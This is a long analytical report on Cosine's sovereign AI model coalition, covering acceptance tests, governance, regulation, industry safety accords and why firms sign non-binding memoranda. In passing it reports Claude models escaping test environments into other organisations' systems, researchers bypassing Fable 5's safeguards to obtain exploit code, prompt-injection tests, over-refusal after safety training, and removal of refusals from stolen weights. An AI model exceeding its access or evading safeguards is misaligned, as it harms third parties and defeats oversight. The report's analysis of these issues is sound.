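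The bank gives the developer 1,000 of the old alerts for use during development and keeps the other 4,000 sealed. The sealed set contains 200 alerts that should be escalated and 3,800 that should be closed. An accuracy target would be useless, because a model that recommended closing every alert would be right 95 per cent of the time and miss every suspicious customer. Real datasets can be this lopsided. *Apertus 1.5* describes a collection of satellite-image questions in which the answer to 97.6 per cent of the yes-or-no questions was "yes".

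The bank sets two targets instead. The model must recommend escalating at least 196 of the 200 suspicious alerts and closing at least 1,900 of the 3,800 false alarms. It must also answer 100 harmless questions about how criminals move money. The bank adds these questions because safety training can make a model refuse too much. Such training made Apertus 1.5 markedly more likely to refuse innocent requests that resembled harmful ones.

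The finished model escalates 197 of the 200 and closes 2,100 of the false alarms, but refuses 30 of the harmless questions. The bank reports a failure. The developer can fix the refusals with a few more days of training, and probably will, because it wants the sale. But an MoU without a binding clause on testing doesn't oblige it to. The developer could also launch the model for other customers that week.

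Even passing the test would leave some doubt. With only 200 suspicious alerts in the test, a model that catches exactly 98 per cent of them could have a true rate of anywhere from about 95 to 99 per cent. At this bank, it could therefore miss between five and 25 suspicious customers a month. The test also measures agreement with investigators, who may have closed cases that involved a crime. A careful bank would run the model alongside its investigators for a few months before letting them rely on it.

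### When members want different things

Cosine's members compete for the same computing time, and training for one of them can make the model worse for another. When the Apertus team fine-tuned its smaller model on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, the model's score on a test with 262,000 tokens dropped from 54.8 to 8.3, while scores on short texts didn't fall. The team had to add another stage of training on long documents. In a coalition, training a model to answer a telecoms company's short customer questions quickly could similarly make it worse at reading a large body of old code for a defence firm.

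No known voting rule settles such conflicts at Cosine, and a rule would matter a great deal. Suppose the twelve reported signatories had one vote each and had to choose one task to receive extra computing. Their preferences here are invented:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four financial firms and PwC (5 votes) | Alerts | Security testing | Old code |
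| Four defence firms (4 votes) | Old code | Security testing | Alerts |
| Three telecoms firms (3 votes) | Security testing | Old code | Alerts |

The same member preferences can produce a different winner under each voting rule. If only first choices count, alerts win with 5 votes, against 4 for old code and 3 for security testing. In a run-off between the top two, the telecoms firms switch from security testing to old code, which wins by 7 votes to 5. If each member gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, security testing wins with 15 points, against 11 for old code and 10 for alerts.

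Without a rule for choosing use cases, Cosine decides. It has reasons to prioritise members who seem most likely to buy, bring usable data or ask for something it already knows how to train, and all of these favour code over clinical trials. This may produce a better model than a vote would, since a committee that tried to give every member something could divide a small budget among too many uses. But a member whose request is rejected may never find out why. Tech.eu describes signatories working directly with Cosine, while Mobile News reports that Vodafone Business will also work with the other members on standards and possible commercial applications, so it isn't clear how much members see of each other's requests. Competition law also gives rivals a reason not to share them fully.

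Cosine can avoid some conflicts by selling more than one product. Its homepage, *Sovereign AI you control*, offers Lumen Sovereign in two sizes from the first quarter of 2027, one with a trillion parameters and one with 200 billion. The smaller one would need about a fifth of the memory, which might suit the banks. Cosine hasn't explained whether both versions have to share the 500,000 GPU-hours. The company also offers to adapt Lumen Sovereign to a customer's own work, or to train an open model of the customer's choice instead. A member that doesn't get its way on the shared model could therefore still pay Cosine for one that suits it.

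### Thomson Reuters chose alone

A large company can also adapt an open model itself, without needing other companies to agree on the use cases. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model with 397 billion parameters. The company chose law, tax and journalism because they match its own business, which is selling information and software to lawyers and accountants and running the Reuters news agency.

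The company worked with Imperial College London, with which it runs a joint research lab. The lab's main problem was forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose old skills as it learns new ones. In one of the methods that worked best, according to Silverman's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, the researchers trained the model hard on the new tasks, then blended its parameters with those of the original model. They also built CapTrack, a set of tests that they ran throughout training to see which general skills were getting worse. To make repeated testing practical, they used only 10 to 15 per cent of the available test questions, and they reserved a different set of tests for the final evaluation.

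The company largely got the improvements it wanted. Compared with Qwen3.5, Thomson's average score rose from 73.3 to 78.4 in law, from 81.9 to 85.1 in tax and from 77.2 to 80.9 in journalistic research. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Chen and colleagues call coding the only domain with mild forgetting and note that they deliberately didn't target it, but factual accuracy also fell in their results, from 76.2 to 73.7. These trade-offs are quite reasonable for a legal publisher but would be wrong for Cosine, because coding is the first priority for Lumen Sovereign.

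Thomson Reuters also ran a blind comparison in which experts rated more than 3,000 conversations. On legal questions, they preferred the company's model, Thomson, in 54 to 64 per cent of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26 to 33 per cent. But Thomson could search the company's licensed legal databases, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models could search only the web, so the comparison tests the databases as much as the model. A customer choosing a research tool would care how well the model and databases work together, but a consortium deciding how to train a model would need to measure the model's contribution separately.

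A plan that counts only GPU-hours may miss most of the cost. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. With at most 368 chips available, it used no more than about 185,000 GPU-hours, though on newer and faster chips than Isambard-AI's. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, outside suppliers and experiments, much of which the company expects to reuse, so the final run was about 1 per cent of the total. If Cosine's costs followed a similar pattern, free supercomputer time would cover only a small part of the cost of serving 30 workflows. The $40 million is also well over twice Cosine's reported funding.

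HSBC could afford to do the same, and would then control every choice after the base model. For a smaller member, or one that needs only a few features, giving advice under an MoU is far cheaper, and the savings may justify having less say.

### A shared base with separate versions

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs Project Tapestry, which aims to give members both a common model and a free choice of use cases. Under the plan in its launch announcement, *Project Tapestry* (2026), members would train a base model together, and each could then build a version that it owns. A hospital group could train its version on medicine and a bank could train its version on financial crime without having to agree on which matters more. The AI Alliance also promises that members' choices of values "never leak into the shared global base".

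During the shared training, each member can keep sensitive data on its own machines by training a copy of the model there and sending only the changed parameters to the centre, which merges them with the other members' changes. This would suit a bank that can't release its case files. The bank would still have to check what it was sending, because parameters can retain fragments of their training text.

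The members still have to choose some things together, including the base model's size, its languages and the proportions of general data. A member that needs a model small enough for a ship's computer can't get one by fine-tuning a base that is too large. The AI Alliance plans to do the technical integration centrally.

On 1 September the AI Alliance published results from trials across India, Australia and the United States. With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Unequal hardware can therefore limit how much one member's data influences another's model, even if the members have equal formal rights.

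In the trials, continued pre-training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Acceptance tests could mislead in the same way, for example if a bank tested a model with multiple-choice questions about money-laundering rules instead of giving it real alerts.

Tapestry also began with MoUs, which were part of the first stage of its roadmap in June 2026, alongside initial sponsors and a steering committee. The AI Alliance planned a small base model and the first members' versions for the end of 2026. It won't attempt a frontier-scale model before summer 2027, and then only if it has secured enough computing, data and money.

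## How do members set governance and security standards?

Governance and security standards cover where data goes after a model has processed it, who else can read it, and whether an auditor could reconstruct a bad decision a year later. A bank can test how well a model investigates money-laundering alerts without learning any of this. Cosine has promised its members a part in writing the standards, as it has with use cases. A standard takes more drafting than a task, because members will all agree that the model should be secure, but a bank, a telecoms company and a shipyard may each mean something different by that.

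### From a phrase to a signature

A broad standard can be made checkable in five steps. The requirement states what must or must not happen, precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it did. A control, such as a locked port or a software rule, enforces the requirement. A test tries to catch the control failing, and the record of the test is the evidence. Finally, a named person signs to accept the result and any remaining risk, so that someone is responsible for dealing with a failed test.

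According to the June publicity, reported in Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026), Lumen Sovereign will run entirely inside a customer's own infrastructure, with no external data transfer. The data involved includes more than the customer files a bank would think of first. Software also produces crash reports, usage counts, licence checks and update requests, some of which can contain pieces of those files. A support engineer who copies an error log to a laptop is also transferring data.

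The members and Cosine might therefore write, "No prompt, document, answer, log or usage record leaves the isolated network, except on an encrypted drive that the bank's duty security officer has approved." The exception is necessary because some results have to leave the network. For example, if the investigators conclude that a customer is laundering money, the bank must report it to the National Crime Agency.

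Mobile News reports that the model can also run air-gapped. On such a network, the remaining steps could look like this:

| Control | Test | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cable or wireless link joins the model's servers to another network | Someone other than the installer traces every cable and scans for radio signals | Dated diagram and scan results | The bank's head of network security |
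| The software makes no outgoing calls | Engineers run it for two weeks on a laboratory network that records every attempted connection | The recording, with an explanation of each attempt | The developer's security lead, then the bank's |
| Only approved drives leave the room | Testers plant 50 fictional customers in the files and try to get them out | A list of attempts and a copy of everything that left | The bank's head of information security |
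| Updates arrive with the developer's digital signature, which reveals tampering | Testers offer the system an altered update | A record that the system rejected it | The bank's operations manager |
| Support staff see no customer data | The bank searches the diagnostic files it hands over for the fictional customers | Search results | The bank's data-protection officer |

The laboratory test is needed because software's attempts to send data out of a sealed room fail silently, so nobody finds out about them. The data would then leave when an engineer plugged in a cable for maintenance.

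People are also sometimes wrong about which systems they have sealed off. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A bank would be wise to repeat the cable inspection after every maintenance visit.

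The test with planted customers needs a pass mark. Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to extract them, some by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read, and all 300 fail. The bank can be 95 per cent confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1 per cent of the time (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). It has learned much less about methods that the testers didn't think of, which a real attacker would look for.

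Even a perfect air gap does not prevent leaks between employees. An employee may ask the model about a colleague's mortgage and get an answer. The air-gap requirement also covers only the finished product, so a bank that shares old alerts with Cosine during the design phase is transferring data externally and needs a separate rule for it.

Some standards depend on people as much as software. In *AI engineering that stays under your control*, Cosine lists what it thinks customers need to control, including users' identities and permissions, the tools an AI agent may run, audit logs, data retention, and human approval. Human approval is easy to build into software. A bank's system can refuse to close an alert until an investigator has logged in and clicked "approve", and a test of the software will succeed every time. But if the bank adds 100 wrong recommendations to its investigators' queue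 and they approve 70 of them, the approval step provides little protection even though the software works as designed.

Most of these checks concern the building and the software around the model, so the members could write them late without much loss. The air gap is a reason to start earlier, because it affects training. A model that will never have web access has to work from the documents it is given and recognise when a question depends on newer information than it has. Cosine would need to train the model to do both. A member that asks only for "an air-gapped version" of the finished model may get one that keeps trying to search the web.

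### Where members get their requirements

Regulated companies base most of their requirements on existing rules. IT Brief UK notes that rules on sensitive data, resilience and governance can restrict how banks and defence firms use AI that others develop and host abroad. These rules bind the members, but Cosine has to follow them only if it accepts them in a contract.

For British banks, the most relevant rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises them. Its 2023 statement on model risk has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which include HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest. A bank must list its models and rank them by how much damage an error could do. People who did not build a model must validate it, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole arrangement. The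 PRA wrote the statement mainly with credit and trading models in mind, but its broad definition of a model would probably cover software that recommends whether to close an alert.

All of this also applies when a bank buys a model. The PRA expects the bank to make sure an outside supplier's model has been validated as strictly as the bank validates its own, and to keep checking the model's results on the bank's own cases. The bank's validators would ask Cosine what data the model was trained on, where it fails and how Cosine knows. If Lumen Sovereign began as somebody else's model, Cosine may be unable to answer the question about training data in full. The validators could still approve the model for narrow tasks after heavier testing, but they would have to explain why.

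The PRA also has rules on outsourcing and other suppliers, in force since 2022. A contract for an important outsourced service has to give the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to information and a right to inspect. The bank also needs a plan for leaving the supplier, including at short notice. Software that runs on the bank's own servers may not count as outsourcing, but the PRA expects equally robust controls wherever the bank depends heavily on a supplier. Cosine is a small developer, so the exit plan deserves some thought. If Cosine failed, a bank with a copy of the model could keep running it but would have no developer to repair it. The bank could ask Cosine to deposit the source code and training records with a third party, who would release them if Cosine failed.

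The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set similar rules for financial firms since January 2025. It applies to the EU subsidiaries of London banks, such as HSBC's in Paris, but not directly to the banks themselves. The subsidiaries' contracts for technology services must specify where the supplier processes data and how it will help after an incident. Contracts for important functions must also include inspection rights, performance targets and a transition period when the contract ends. The largest firms must have testers attack their live systems at least every three years, and a supplier may have to take part. DORA also affects LSEG as a supplier, because in November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors put its data business on their first list of 19 critical technology suppliers, which they oversee directly.

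Defence firms answer more to their customer than to a regulator. In the UK Government's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence promises its teams frameworks for the "early identification and resolution of safety, legal and ethical risks", and insists that its approach should enable the use of AI rather than constrain it. The policy sets out five ethical principles and is mainly for the government's own use. In 2024, a directive called JSP 936 turned the principles into duties for the ministry's staff.

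Suppliers face stricter rules in their contracts. The ministry grades each contract by cyber risk, and a defence standard lists the controls for each grade. A contractor must then impose suitable controls on any subcontractor that handles the ministry's information. If BAE Systems ran Lumen Sovereign on its own isolated network, Cosine might never handle such information and could avoid most of these requirements. But a Cosine engineer repairing the model there might need a security clearance.

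These sources can conflict. A bank wants detailed logs because an auditor may ask about a decision years later, but a defence firm may see the same logs as secrets that somebody could steal. DORA may require a right to inspect the supplier's premises, while a defence customer wants as few visitors as possible in a building where Cosine works on its project. Applying the strictest version of every rule would not resolve this, because one strict rule could require keeping all logs and another could require keeping none. A short common standard with separate annexes for banking and defence would work better, and Cosine could implement much of it through settings that each customer controls.

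In the design phase, a member can mostly only warn Cosine. It can say that its validators will refuse any model without a record of training data, so that Cosine can start keeping one. The member's own staff cannot waive this rule. Cosine has reason to listen, because a model that fails validation at one British bank will probably fail at the others.

### FINOS and MindForge

Financial firms have already written AI standards together, and Lumen Sovereign's members don't have to start with an empty page.

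FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Its members include Citi, Morgan Stanley and other large banks, as well as technology companies. Contributors from both groups wrote its AI Governance Framework on a public website where anyone can propose changes. The framework lists the risks of using AI in a financial firm alongside ways to prevent or detect them, and links the entries to official rules and technical standards. One entry covers leaks of confidential information to a model hosted by an outside company, which an air gap prevents. Another covers leaks through the index that a model uses to search a firm's documents. An air gap doesn't prevent these leaks, because the person who shouldn't see a document may work at the firm.

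Project MindForge began in Singapore in 2023 under the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. The first participants included the banks DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citi, HSBC and Standard Chartered, as well as Google Cloud, Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture. They published a paper that sorted the risks of generative AI into seven areas, from accountability to cyber security. Insurers and investment firms joined a second phase, which produced a handbook on managing AI risk, with examples from the participants' practice.

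Neither text is binding, and FINOS has no inspectors to check whether banks follow its catalogue. The MindForge handbook carries more weight because MAS backs it. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management, and the handbook is meant to help firms put such expectations into practice. MAS guidelines are not law either, but MAS can consider a firm's disregard for them when judging how well the firm manages risk. A bank in Singapore would therefore want a good reason for taking a different approach.

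Both groups wrote about how a financial firm should use AI, regardless of who made the model. They could ask for a filter or a review committee, but had no model of their own to change. Lumen Sovereign's members could ask which of the risks on the same lists Cosine can reduce in training. HSBC, which took part in MindForge and reportedly signed with Cosine, could apply its MindForge experience to its work with Cosine.

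### What the developers have agreed

The largest developers have also written standards, but with quite different contents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord on frontier models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and describes it as self-regulation.

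Mascellino explains that each company should have four layers of checking. The first is a set of controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should also make sure that its models don't break into systems on their own. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

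The original text had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

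The companies have been specific about who tests and who signs off, but much vaguer about what is required and what counts as a pass. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so two could adopt very different ones and both comply. The auditor is due a month before the standards it will presumably audit against, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Nothing in the reports suggests that the public will see the results.

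LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines "binding" but adds that the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord in many ways as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

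An outside auditor is more reliable than a company's own assurances, provided the auditor has enough access and can report what it finds. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The problem is milder at a bank, where the validators are employees but the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority can ask to see their work.

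The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are broader and softer. They grew out of a meeting King Charles held in September at a Scottish estate with AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with the participants. The ten principles include caution at the frontier, safety and honesty "by design", a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and human accountability where the stakes are highest.

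It isn't clear who has signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only that people from those companies and others took part, and adds that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), no body checks whether companies follow the principles, though critics can quote them when a company does not.

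Some of the principles could still be made checkable. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that one practical implication of the accountability principle is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about matters such as health or justice. A hospital could require that, within five working days, every patient can reach a doctor with the power to change the decision. It could test this with invented patients, count how many got through and have the medical director sign the result. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, similarly said in the foundation's announcement that it is up to engineers to turn the principles into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

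A government can also develop tests with a single company. On 12 June 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed an MoU with Microsoft. Lee reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) that the two will jointly develop ways of testing models, including how safely they operate in different languages, and share information on good practice and governance frameworks. They will also explore how Singapore could get access to frontier models for testing.

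Testing in other languages is a good example of what a government can add. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in Malay or Tamil, and an American developer may not check for this thoroughly. Microsoft is an odd partner in one respect, since IMDA concedes that it is not a leading frontier developer like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Lee doesn't report whether the MoU lets Singapore test those models, or any model before its release. IMDA and Microsoft are still working on the testing method, so there is no pass mark.

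| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | What it covers | Who checks | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen Sovereign memoranda | Cosine and the reported signatories | Security and governance of one model | Members, during early access | Members can decline to buy |
| FINOS framework | Banks and technology companies | Risks of using AI in a financial firm | Each firm | No penalty |
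| MindForge | Financial and technology firms, with MAS | Managing AI risk in a financial firm | Each firm; MAS may ask | MAS may think less of its risk management |
| Joint Commitment | Six companies and the White House | Dangerous capabilities and misbehaving models | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No known penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, with developers and others | Values for building and using AI | Nobody | Public criticism |
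| Singapore–Microsoft MoU | IMDA and Microsoft | Methods for testing safety | Not yet settled | No known penalty |

### Who is left out?

Customers set standards to protect themselves. Lumen Sovereign could pass every test in the air-gap table and still help a member's employee write malicious software, because none of those tests covers what the model will help its users do. The Joint Commitment's signatories have at least listed biological, chemical and cyber dangers, which a bank has no particular reason to do.

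Members' wishes may make severe misuse easier. Cosine's early target areas include cyber security and adversarial testing, in which a model looks for weaknesses in a system as an attacker would. Members who buy the model for this work will complain if it refuses to carry out attacks. Money-laundering investigators also want it to discuss crime freely. Each request is reasonable, but together they push Cosine towards a model that refuses less.

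The air gap makes this harder. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for signs of an attack and cut off the user. Cosine will not see what happens on an isolated network, because its customers are paying for that privacy, so it has to rely on each member to keep logs and read them. Every member that runs the model also holds a copy of its parameters. If somebody steals a copy, Cosine cannot switch it off, and the thief can remove the model's refusals with a little more training.

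How much a theft would matter depends on how capable the model turns out to be. Lumen Sovereign will probably be weaker than the leading American models, and anyone can already download strong Chinese models, so a stolen copy might add little to what an attacker could get for free. If it did add something, that would most likely come from the model's training in security work.

The public is paying for Cosine's time on Isambard-AI, yet no trade union, consumer group or patients' organisation is among the reported signatories. The Alan Turing Institute, one of the partners, may come closest to representing the wider public. Cosine's open request for input in July was a decent start, but people who responded have no early access to the model and nothing to withhold if Cosine ignores their suggestions.

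Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but made a related criticism of the leading developers. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Adding a dozen large customers to the discussion only partly addresses his criticism.

Defenders of the arrangement can fairly reply that regulated buyers demand more evidence than almost anyone else. An ordinary software company may buy a model after a week's trial, while a bank has to validate it independently, keep records and name a responsible manager. Public regulators can inspect all of this, and some exist to protect people outside the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority requires banks to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and the Information Commissioner enforces data-protection law. If a bank freezes a customer's account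 because the model wrongly flagged her, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman, whereas few people harmed by an ordinary chatbot's mistake have a comparable place to complain.

Members' customers have some protection, and the public has a limited voice through the regulators. Regulation of members does less to protect people with no connection to any of them. A financial regulator considers whether a model endangers the bank, its customers or the financial system. Its remit does not cover whether the model could help someone attack a hospital or make a poison. Defence rules focus on protecting secrets and governing the ministry's own use of AI.

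The government is better placed than the members to close this gap. It gave Cosine the computing time, and it runs the AI Security Institute, which tests models for these dangers. It could make such an award conditional on the institute testing the model and publishing a summary. It is unclear whether it asked Cosine for anything like this. The test would have to happen before members receive copies to run on their own machines, because Cosine can improve later versions but can't be sure of recalling those copies.

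## Why do institutions sign, and do they follow through?

Signing Cosine's memorandum takes a large company some staff time and perhaps a paragraph in a press release. The possible return justifies that effort even if Lumen Sovereign will probably fail. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how many expect to use the model.

### What each side wants

Cosine probably gains most from being associated with well-known companies such as HSBC and BAE Systems. A buyer at an insurance company will have heard of them but may never have heard of a developer with 30 employees. Investors also like to see likely customers before investing, and the government's fund holds an option to invest in Cosine's next round.

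The members also tell Cosine what customers want before it uses its computing time. Otherwise it could find out only by building something and trying to sell it. But a bank that pays nothing for its requests has no reason to limit them, so Cosine still has to guess which ones the bank would pay for.

OpenAI was already well known when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government. Presumably the company wanted a way into public-sector work and good sites for data centres, while ministers wanted investment and a partnership to announce.

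Members have reasons to sign besides influencing the model. Early access would show a bank's engineers what a model on their own servers can do with their own files, which is useful to know even if the bank then buys from another supplier. A member may also want a second supplier in reserve, particularly if it is a bank, because banks need a plan for leaving any important supplier. Hazell reports that at London Tech Week, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices, rather than owning every layer of the technology. Similarly, a company that could credibly move to Lumen Sovereign might get better terms from an American developer without moving. But this leverage is limited for now because the model doesn't exist yet.

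Some reasons for signing have little to do with the model. Signing gives an executive in charge of AI a project to show the board. BAE Systems and BT sell to the government that gave Cosine its computing time, and supporting something ministers like is sensible when signing requires so little of them. No signatory has given this as a reason, and one would be unlikely to.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

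On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5.21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export order that made it switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models. Its other models remained available.

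Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got the model back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

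The withdrawal of Fable 5 can't explain why Cosine's original signatories joined, because Anthropic released the model on 9 June, the day after Cosine announced its coalition. Only Vodafone Business, which joined later, could have had the withdrawal in mind. Hazell, who works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, thinks the episode sums up the whole case for sovereign AI. He writes that British firms had already started building on the model, but they had had access to it for only three days.

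It is still a good example of dependence, and not only because of the outage. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back from 26 June, but when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for Anthropic's international partners. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, a condition that some banks could find harder to accept than an occasional outage. A customer that runs a model on its own servers can avoid these problems.

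A hypothetical British bank that saves £20,000 every working day by using Fable 5 would have lost £240,000 over the 12 full working days when the model was unavailable, if it had nothing else to use. If an older Anthropic model did the work 80 per cent as well, the loss would have been £48,000. An interruption like that hardly justifies a second supplier. A year without any American model would cost the same bank about £5 million, and members that worry about dependence are probably thinking of a loss closer to that size.

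### Signing while expecting failure

Suppose joining a coalition costs a bank £150,000 in staff time, and the bank sees a 10 per cent chance of a £3 million benefit. The expected benefit is £300,000, twice the cost, so the bank should sign even though it is 90 per cent sure it will get nothing. It would break even at a 5 per cent chance.

The bank can also stop early, which makes signing even more attractive. Suppose it spends £30,000 in the first two months and can by then recognise two thirds of the projects that will fail. It then spends the other £120,000 in only 40 per cent of cases: the 10 per cent that will succeed and the 30 per cent that will fail but don't show it yet. The expected cost falls to £78,000, and the break-even chance to about 2.4 per cent.

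A payment would change the calculation:

| What the bank puts in | Cost if it stays to the end | Lowest chance of success at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time, with the option to stop early | £150,000 | 2.4% |
| Staff time, with no early exit | £150,000 | 5% |
| Staff time and a £200,000 joining fee | £350,000 | 12% |
| Staff time and £1 million paid in advance | £1.15 million | 38% |

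An outsider who sees the bank sign an ordinary MoU can infer only that the bank thinks there is at least a small chance of success. If the bank had paid £1 million in advance, the outsider could infer much more.

Twelve signatures are weaker evidence of a project's merit when the companies didn't decide independently. A bank, for example, may join because a rival has joined and it doesn't want the model to suit only the rival's work. If several companies join for that reason, their signatures and the first company's together reflect only one judgment about the project itself, because the later companies were responding to a competitor.

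The £3 million should count only the benefit of membership, not the full benefit of having the model, because Cosine plans to sell Lumen Sovereign commercially and a bank that doesn't sign can probably buy it later. If the bank could get £2.5 million of the value that way, membership would add only £500,000. A 10 per cent chance of that is worth £50,000, a third of the cost of the staff time. Such a bank would do better to wait for the finished product and let its competitors explain what they need. Some members may not have done this calculation, and any that did and still signed must think their own needs are unusual, or value the publicity and the information.

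### Why merger parties keep their word

Cathy Hwang's research on company acquisitions points the other way. For *Deal Momentum*, she interviewed twelve deal lawyers by telephone in May and June 2016, nine from law firms and three from companies' legal departments. Most had trained or practised in New York or California. They described a pattern Hwang calls "stickiness", in which merger parties who sign a non-binding document almost always go on to sign a contract on similar terms. A party that wants to change a term normally gives a reason.

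Fear of a lawsuit doesn't explain why parties follow through on non-binding agreements. Of the twelve lawyers in Hwang's study, only two had heard of anyone threatening to sue over such an agreement. One lawyer put a non-binding notice on practically every page, and others advised clients not to sign the document at all. Hwang also searched ten years of litigation in New York and Delaware and found fewer than fifty published opinions on such disputes, while companies announced 9,802 American deals in 2014 alone.

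The lawyers also did not think that backing out does much harm to a company's reputation in the wider market. One said that the money of a buyer who often backs out is as good as anyone else's.

Hwang's main explanation is that the parties sign when the deal is already likely. By then the buyer has usually seen the important financial information and the bankers have settled the price. The lawyers then spend weeks on a much larger investigation, but it mostly confirms what the buyer already believes.

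The document still helps organise the work. It gives a board of directors something to vote on, and one lawyer described preparing term sheets that the other side might never see. It also creates a moral obligation. People who negotiated a price don't like to go back on their word, especially when they will deal with each other almost daily for months and may end up in the same company. The law firms also have their own reputations to protect, because they will work on other mergers even if their clients never do.

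Hwang (2019) argues in *Faux Contracts* that the process of making a contract is valuable in itself, with or without enforcement. It forces the parties to work out what they are agreeing to and builds enough trust for them to risk more money on the next step. Parties also put binding and non-binding terms in the same document to encourage each other to keep to it. In Hwang's account, reputation matters to them within the deal rather than across the market.

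Hwang's evidence is too limited to establish that term sheets "almost always" lead to a deal. She relied on twelve lawyers' recollections and had no count of how many term sheets led to one, because the parties rarely publish them. One Silicon Valley partner told her that deals fall apart "all the time" before an acquisition agreement, for instance when a buyer finds something better or loses faith in the managers. That is hard to reconcile with "almost always", unless the partner meant deals that never reached a term sheet. Hwang's argument about timing seems more secure. Public companies generally avoid term sheets, because signing one might oblige them to tell investors, and they still complete their mergers.

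### A dozen members and no price

Cosine's coalition lacks most of what made the parties to those deals follow through. A merger document usually includes a price, so a buyer who later offers less has visibly broken its word. Nobody has reported a price in the Lumen memoranda. A bank that decides in 2027 not to buy the model will not have broken its word, and it can keep a promise to "help define" the standards with very little participation, such as sending someone to two meetings.

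The lack of exclusivity also reduces the pressure to decide. A company that has agreed to negotiate with only one buyer gives up other offers while the talks continue, so it has good reason to press for a decision. As far as outsiders know, Cosine and its members can talk to whomever they like for as long as they like. Membership therefore requires little commitment, but neither side has a deadline for deciding.

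Group size also affects follow-through. When only two companies sign, each notices at once if the other stops responding. In a group of twelve that includes three telecoms companies, one of them can leave the work to the other two and still get a model that understands telecoms. Its staff may feel some embarrassment, but much less than a negotiator in a two-company deal who has to face the same person every morning.

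Publicity may be the biggest difference between these memoranda and preliminary merger documents. Merger parties keep their preliminary documents secret, so the documents have little use except to move the deal along. Cosine announced its memorandum on the opening day of London Tech Week, and a signatory that mainly wanted to be seen supporting British AI achieved that aim the same day.

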